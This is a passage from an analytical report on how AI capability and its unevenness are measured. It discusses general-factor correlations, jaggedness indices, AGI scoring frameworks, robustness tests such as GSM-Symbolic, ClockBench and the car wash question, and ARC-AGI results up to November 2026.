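The benchmarks also overlap, and Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: Raven's matrices, where the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a correlation this low suggests that a different choice of tests could produce a much weaker general factor.

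Research concentrates on a few abilities. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 papers on language models from 2023 to 2025 into 14 domains of ability. Understanding the meaning of language accounted for 22.3% of the papers and reasoning for 21.3%, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. These figures count papers rather than benchmarks, but Fang and colleagues also cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which reasoning alone made up 18.5% of everything tested. A general factor calculated from such benchmarks reflects which abilities researchers prefer to measure.

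The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear in human test scores without any general ability, and his argument applies to AI too. Suppose each test draws on a random 73% of a large pool of small, independent skills. Any two tests will then share many skills and correlate at about 0.73, just as if one ability lay behind both. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) mentions the dispute over what a general factor shows and concludes that evaluators should drop the idea of a hidden quantity called intelligence and measure breadth of performance directly.

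A more technical problem affects every score in these analyses. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that the usual statistics treat mistakes as random noise around a true ability. This is fairly reasonable for people, since a tired student slips on questions more or less at random. But a model's score can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings or the surrounding text, and asking more questions in the same style will not average out the shift. If all the benchmarks in an analysis use a format that suits certain models, the format alone will make those models look generally able.

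### Comparing one model with people

None of this locates a system's failures. Two systems can have the same average, as Dhar and colleagues note, although one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They propose measuring generality by how success falls off with difficulty. Let ψ(h) be a system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of its successes. The spread S comes from

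S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

and generality is 1/S. The intention is that a system which solves every easy task and then declines cleanly should rate as more general than one with scattered successes. As written, however, the formula penalizes strength. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 1.22. One that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets only 0.43, although it can do all that the weaker system can and more.

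Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use human performance as the yardstick instead. Meredith Ringel Morris also led the "Levels of AGI" paper. On this approach a model is smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it is far better or far worse than people overall. For each task i, the calculation takes the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ:

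z = (x − μ) / σ, clipped to lie between −C and C.

Clipping means that any value above the limit C, for example 3, counts as 3, and any value below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ],

where z̄ is their mean. An index of 0 means that the model stands equally far above or below people on everything. The J of Shu and Wei, by contrast, measured how unevenly training improved a model's skills and had no human baseline.

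Their worked example uses two tasks. AIME 2025 is a 15-point mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is the first set of Chollet's visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
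| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model improved at both tasks but more at the puzzles, so its profile became more even. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method. Two tasks cannot establish that Gemini, let alone AI in general, is becoming less jagged.

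The example also shows how much the index depends on the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics, so it had little room to improve there but plenty on the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, giving an index of 0.47.

The indices depend just as much on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics scores are relative to talented students, and the puzzle scores to a broader group. Ordinary adults would solve few AIME problems, so if they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

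Clipping can even make the index fall when the gap between a model's abilities has widened. Suppose a model has raw z-scores of 6 and 0, and its successor has 8 and 1. The gap has widened from 6 to 7, so the unclipped index rises from 3 to 3.5. After clipping at 3, the scores are (3, 0) and then (3, 1), and the index falls from 1.5 to 1. Morris and colleagues call the ceiling "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people, which correspond to z-scores of 2.3 and 3.1. They clip scores because a task that no person can do would otherwise make the index infinite. But this is a serious problem for measuring AI in 2026, because a model that proves famous theorems counts as no stronger in mathematics than the best person in a thousand, and the index will miss further growth in the abilities that make models look like savants.

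### How abilities can be both correlated and uneven

Suppose three models take a mathematics test and a vision test, and the scores are z-scores relative to people.

| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The model that is best at mathematics is also best at vision. The correlation between the two is 1, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between models. Yet every model is four human standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision, and this gap does not narrow as models improve from A to C.

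Correlation compares each model with the average of the other models, so it doesn't reflect a weakness they all share. The jaggedness index does, because it compares each model with people. A general factor of 75% therefore isn't evidence that AI has a humanlike profile, nor is a high jaggedness index evidence that its abilities are unrelated.

If a model fails at a task that models of similar general strength usually manage, its other abilities are probably weaker than they looked. We learn little about its other abilities when the task is hard for nearly all models, such as counting objects in a picture.

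Real models fit this pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave their three tests to small groups of people and checked whether people and models found the same versions hard. Pairs of people typically agreed closely (median correlation 0.79). GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) were in the human range, but the other eight models had correlations near zero or below, so some did relatively better on the versions that people found hard.

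People solved about 81% of Raven's matrices as pictures but only 43% to 44% when the patterns consisted of letters and symbols. Models generally did better with text than with images. In the search for hidden tokens, people mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while the models had the full record of moves but often failed to use it. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one version when a written description accompanied the image. The human figure for the picture puzzles came from earlier research, and the other human groups had only 9 to 11 members, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact correlations.

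### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent attempt to measure an AI system's whole profile of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top, about ten to twenty broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. The paper selects ten broad abilities, sets tasks for each, and gives each one 10% of the total score. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

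| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled in two years, but the ten scores did not become more even. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1 because mathematics and reasoning rose sharply while memory storage stayed at zero. Memory storage covers tasks that people find simple, such as recalling today what a colleague said yesterday. Factor analysis could not have found this weakness, because a test on which every model scores zero has no variation and so cannot correlate with anything.

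The scores are old by the standards of AI. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still relies on their table. The scale also has a low ceiling, since it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that row.

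*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, rates this approach highly for using established tests and for naming its comparison group precisely. It also finds that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories and still get 9 points toward general intelligence for its speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable and that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

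Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way of averaging instead of the weights. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A generalized mean has a setting, p, that controls how far this goes:

Mₚ = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sᵢ are the scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls toward 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, and below 0 it is stricter still. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% (a slightly different total from the one in the table) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

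The stricter measure, the geometric mean, fits the intuition that a memory failure can spoil many otherwise easy jobs, but it depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With the scores in the table, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. Replacing zeros with one hundredth would give about 39% for the same scores. The measure is also very sensitive to improvement in a single ability. Raising the memory score from 0% to 30% would lift the ordinary average by 3 points, to 60%, but the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. Whether that is sensible depends on how many tasks need the missing ability, which neither formula measures.

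Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of its work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They consider these workarounds inefficient and liable to make a system seem more general than it is. Their warning is fair for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. For shorter tasks, a user may not care whether the system remembers something or looks it up, as long as the method works every time.

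### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind proposed another framework in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell also led the 2023 analysis that found three factors.

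Evaluators first test the system on private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. They then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, which avoids the dispute about how to weight the faculties.

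Percentiles need no arbitrary clipping limit, but they can't show further progress once a system outperforms everyone. Burnell and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether a system can match people in every faculty, so its weakest faculty matters more to them than its strongest.

One of their reference points is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities correlate, which raises the proportion, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, only about one person in 11 would qualify. A system may therefore fall below the median on one faculty and still be as evenly able as most people, though this does not extend to a score near the bottom of the human range.

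The framework has so far produced no scores for real systems, and its published profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are especially lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), launched a public competition to create the missing tests. Evidence on how the ten faculties relate to practical work is also still missing, so it is unclear whether a low percentile in attention, for example, would predict failure at office work.

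Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model without them. They admit that a better harness would then make the same model count as more intelligent, as if picking up a calculator made a person cleverer. Under this rule, a system with a reliable notebook might earn a good percentile for memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would consider the notebook a contortion. Evaluators following the two approaches could therefore disagree about whether the same product has a gap.

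### One system or several

The need for an agreed profile became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. It compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person. One of these tests is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

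Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks. The comparison found evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence but none on others, because nobody had tested Astra on them. The three percentages also don't form a profile of Astra's strengths and weaknesses, because without human scores on the same tests, 57.9% on one benchmark could represent greater ability than 97.6% on another.

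AGI Society also distinguishes Astra's achievements from those of related models. Within days of the claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. Since abilities spread across several systems don't all belong to any one of them, the solution is better evidence of OpenAI's progress than of Astra's breadth. The society's table is open to the same objection, because it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

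The distinction becomes less clear if a company sells several models as one product. Burnell and colleagues would test such a product as a single system, and it would have the strengths of all its parts if it reliably chose the right one for each task. The two best-known results of November 2026 are not the profile of any one system, even in this sense, because no product combines the models that produced them. Anthropic's Claude produced the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score on the elementary questions of Kelly and colleagues.

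## Controlled tests of brittleness

A profile of abilities shows how well a model does under particular test conditions, but not whether it would do as well if the questions were rephrased. To find out, researchers take a task that a model can do, change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name or the style of a clock face, and measure how far the score falls.

Such an experiment needs a control, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This happens because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the more probable candidates. If a model misses one altered question, the alteration may not be the cause. Researchers can check by repeating the original question many times, or they can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word.

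### School arithmetic with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, is the best-known test of this kind. It took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times produced 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which the researchers gave to 25 models.

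Changing only the names made little difference on average. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, even though the new numbers were about as large as the old ones. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the center of their score range on the new versions. If the changes didn't matter, only about half would. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original questions were in the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

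They also stress the spread in scores between versions, which was more than 12 percentage points for one small model and about 15 for another. Spreads of that size don't show any special sensitivity to names and numbers, because chance alone could produce them. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points.

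Another part of the study made the problems longer by adding conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A further price cut after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition. But these conditions change the answer, so the result shows that longer problems are harder, which is also true for people.

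The most famous result came from adding a sentence that doesn't affect the answer to a math problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on questions like this fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly worse. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant sentence mostly didn't help.

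Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Their results also fit a milder explanation. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model trained on such problems may learn to use every number it is given, even if it is able to reason.

These failures date from 2024. The exam by Kelly and colleagues uses a similar design to test the models of November 2026. Its variants, Faisal explains, change the wording, objects or layout of a question. Images caused most of the errors, and the best models made few errors of any kind on a single try, so altered text probably causes far fewer errors in current models than it did in those of 2024. The evidence on arithmetic is thin, because the exam has only 12 plain arithmetic prompts, from three families of questions.

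### Clock faces

Misreading analog clocks is among the best-documented elementary failures of AI models in 2025 and 2026. The main test is ClockBench, which Alek Safar built from 180 clock faces in 36 designs, with different numerals and orientations. Models must read the time or recognize that it is impossible, add or subtract some time, turn a hand by a given angle and convert to other time zones. At the launch in September 2025, the best of 11 models scored 13.3% and five people averaged 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

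Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a later best clock score of 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. It contrasts this with the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though the two results may come from different systems. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best clock score had reached 66.7% by September 16, 2026. That was before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the figure doesn't show whether the newest models still misread clocks. If scores kept rising at the previous year's pace, the newest models could be close to the human score.

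More reasoning doesn't reliably help. On an older leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 Pro, which does far more reasoning, scored 11.1%. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) found that models also did worse than expected on clocks in real-world scenes, so Safar's unusual designs are not the only problem.

In a controlled comparison, *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a hand almost perfectly when its tip reached the numerals, but accuracy fell sharply when the hand was too short to reach them. To read a short hand, a model has to extend its line outward to the numerals, and it often gets the direction wrong. This accounts for part of the trouble models have with clocks, and it explains why the shorter hour hand causes more errors than the minute hand. The same weakness would probably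 affect how models read speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges, where an error could matter more.

### A small model and a sliding puzzle

Because commercial training data is secret, Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small model from scratch on a single task, the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, a player uses the one empty square in a four-by-four grid to slide 15 numbered tiles into order.

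Bhatia invented a language with 17 tokens, or symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a period to mark the end. Each sentence begins with 16 tokens that describe the starting board. Each token after that names the tile that slides into the empty square, until a period shows that the puzzle is solved. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional "teacher" program and wrote the solutions as sentences. The model used the same basic architecture as ChatGPT and learned only to predict the next token, which in this language means choosing the next move.

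The untrained model played at random, and most of its moves were impossible. Bhatia tested the trained model on 3,000 new random boards. It repeated the teacher's exact moves on 2,996 of them, found another solution for two and failed on two. It can't have memorized the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had seen only a million.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from completion. The model made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so it wasn't guessing.

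The cause was the choice of training boards. Most random boards need at least 30 moves to solve. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The model was nearly perfect on the kinds of boards it had seen and got worse as the boards became easier, which is the opposite of how a human learner fails.

Every training solution passes through a board one move from completion, so the model had handled that situation about a million times. But it had always reached such a board through a long series of moves, and had never seen one written out at the start of a sentence. What it learned evidently depended on how the board was reached, even though that doesn't change the correct move.

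The experiment shows that a model can get near-perfect results on thousands of random tests and still fail the easiest cases, and that this can happen without memorization. It doesn't show how often large models fail this way, because they train on far more varied material, including explanations of puzzles as well as solutions, and can write a program to search for the answer. Adding easy boards to Bhatia's training data would presumably fix this failure, and developers of large models make such fixes all the time. But for large models too, test questions drawn from the same source as the training data won't reveal what that source leaves out.

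Commercial image generators can also fall back on whatever is common in their data. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks. When the request didn't mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. In October 2026, the 20 current models in the study drew three requested times correctly in only 34% of images. Describing the positions of the hands in words didn't help, but supplying a drawing of a dial raised the figure to 75%. Drawing a clock is a different skill from reading one, so these results don't explain the ClockBench scores.

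### Right on average and right every time

Karpathy's car wash example became the best-known case of early 2026 in which models failed an elementary question. In February, Wunderlich asked 53 models whether a user who wanted to wash a car should walk or drive the 50 meters to the car wash (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Forty-two recommended walking, usually because the distance was short. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking there and then driving the car through the wash, although the car was still at home. As with the small kiwis, a detail that should not affect the answer triggered a habitual response.

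Wunderlich then asked every model the same question ten times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 gave mixed answers. GPT-5, which had passed the first test, was right seven times out of ten. Strength at other tasks was a poor predictor of success on this question. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, was right all ten times, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

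Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later polled 35 models, of which 22 still answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". Opper, which ran both tests, sells access to AI models and recommends its own tools to fix such errors, but anyone can repeat the question. Both tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the failures reflect models available in the first half of 2026.

The mixed answers show why consistency needs to be measured separately. Suppose two models each attempt every question four times and get 90% of their answers right.

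| | Average success | Right at least once | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on nine questions in ten, always wrong on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A 90% chance of being right on each attempt at any question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

The second model can answer almost everything, but its users would have to check every answer. The final figure in the last row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance of ten consecutive right answers is only 35%.

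Real models can differ more in consistency than in what they can do at least once. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the causes of faults in computer systems, with three attempts per case. Sol solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once. But Luna solved 32–36% of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 7–8% for Sol. With one method, Luna's score on a single run ranged from 62% to 76%, enough to reverse a comparison between two methods.

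The pattern also holds for images. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis asked models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. The models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. On Kelly and colleagues' much easier questions, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

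*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt may cause failures later even if it causes none in a small sample. Wunderlich's five models that succeeded on all ten attempts could have failed on the eleventh. A company that plans to run a model a million times a day needs far more than ten trials, or a way to catch the errors.

### People, faulty questions and patches

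People make mistakes on such questions too. When 10,000 of them answered the car wash question for Wunderlich, 71.5% chose to drive. That is close to GPT-5's seven out of ten, but the survey doesn't show whether any one person would change their answer, whereas GPT-5 answered the same question differently across its ten attempts. Some of the people may also have tapped a button without thinking. Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human comparison group. They assert that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much. This is plausible for changed names but less so for the kiwi problem, since a child who expects every number in a problem to matter might subtract five as well.

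A model's failure can also be due to the prompt's wording. *The Car Wash Test* notes that the original car wash prompt gave only the distance and asked whether to walk or drive, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user didn't need the car. Wunderlich's version rules out that assumption by stating the purpose of the trip.

Some benchmark questions have no correct answer, or list a wrong one as correct. The AI Index reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions on nine benchmarks are invalid, with the highest rate on GSM8K, the source of the kiwi problem. The 42% may apply only to the 50 GSM8K questions that looked most suspicious. If it applied to the whole benchmark, high scores would mean little. The index's chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty. On that reading, the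 reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions, or 1.6% of the 1,319 in the test set, though more could remain among the questions they didn't check.

In a test built from templates, one faulty template spoils 50 questions, so Mirzadeh and colleagues rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. Wrong answer keys can't explain much of the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found, because the top five models reached the expected answer at least once in every family. Ambiguous questions might explain some of it, since a model could switch between two reasonable readings.

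Once a failure is famous, developers can train on it, and discussions of the answer spread across the web. In the discussion thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, a user reports that Google's search AI could identify the car wash test by name and explain why models fail it. Correct answers from the newest models would therefore be weak evidence of better common sense. Clock scores are harder to interpret. ClockBench keeps most of its clocks private, which prevents simple memorization, but a developer could generate millions of practice clocks. Testing the same models on pressure gauges would show whether they had learned to read pointers in general or only clocks.

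The car wash question can be tested the same way, by keeping its structure and changing the story. For example, someone who wants a broken bicycle fixed at a shop 50 meters away could ask whether to bring it or leave it at home to save effort. A model that answers the car wash question correctly but recommends leaving the bicycle at home has learned only the answer to that question.

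## Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Changing the car wash question to one about a bicycle tests whether a model has learned more than a single answer, but the two questions are still closely related. Researchers who want to measure general ability give a model tasks it can't have practiced and see how quickly it learns them.

Suppose two systems can do the same hundred office tasks. One learned every task through long training, while the other can learn any task of this sort from a few examples. Both would do equally well on a test of those hundred tasks. But if a company using them switches to new accounting software, the first system needs more training from its developer, while the second can learn the software in an afternoon.

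Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which is meant to capture this difference. The best-known attempts to measure this efficiency are three tests called ARC-AGI, run by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The test-taker then gets one more "before" grid and has to produce the "after". In one public puzzle, green lines form loops and squiggles on a black background. In every "after" grid, the black cells inside a closed green loop have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. Test-takers have to infer this rule, and most people see it after two or three pairs. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering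 to fill loops with yellow won't help.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but has harder rules. People with no training have solved every puzzle, though the average person tested gets only about 60% right.

For years, larger models and more training data did little for scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer, which ARC Prize (2025) dates to 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and extra prompts and code, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten entries in that table have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test can no longer rank the best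 models.

A system doesn't have to be general to do fairly well on these puzzles. The winning paper in *ARC Prize 2025* described a network with only 7 million adjustable numbers that solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Neither system can read English. The puzzles have different rules but share a format, which a specialized system can exploit. A high score is therefore much better evidence of general ability when it comes from a model that also does many other things.

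### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in late March 2026, consists of small video games. Players have to act to get information, which the earlier puzzles present all at once. Zeng and colleagues describe how, at each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and the actions currently allowed. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal.

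One game, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only colored cells and has to discover which are walls, which ones the controls move, and what a guard does. ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play tu93 in a special setup that let the model write and run its own code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one for the combat rules and another for the patrols' movements. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

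Anyone can practice on 25 public games, but the official scores for commercial models come from a "semi-private" set. ARC Prize (2026) points out that a model can't have memorized these games, because ARC Prize doesn't publish them. A company could still generate large numbers of similar games and train on those.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. In its analysis of Astra, the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If the baseline is 40, a model that finishes in 40 actions gets full marks and one that takes 200 gets much less. A total of 100% means that the model completed every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

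The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it is a higher standard than average human performance. That is why OpenAI could estimate the average tester's score at only 48%. A model can also write pages of reasoning before each move without losing points, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needs, but not how much computation it uses.

### From under 1% to 100%

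The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%, although GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Doing very well on one kind of unfamiliar task had helped little with another, as one would expect if the models' ability were a collection of trained skills.

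A simpler part of the explanation was that the official harness kept poor records. ARC Prize had published 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the games, with the model's reasoning beside each move. These led OpenAI engineers to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, where they noticed the problem. They changed two settings, which nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, to 38.3%.

Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% a few days earlier, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model was now ahead. That compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games with Opus 5's score on the semi-private ones. Even in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had also tripled its semi-private score, it would have reached about 23%, still behind Opus 5.

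GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between steps. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the two figures come from different harnesses, and admits that her own publication, The Next Web, had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about eight weeks.

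With its reasoning preserved, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The official score doesn't reflect this margin because it is capped at 100%.

Other companies caught up within two months. The standard-harness scores for the three newer models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher scores come from ARC Prize's table of results. That table doesn't label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model's score is too high to come from the standard harness.

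| Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's model leads in one column and Anthropic's in the other, so even the ranking depends on the harness. Smaller models were still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though a better harness might raise that score too.

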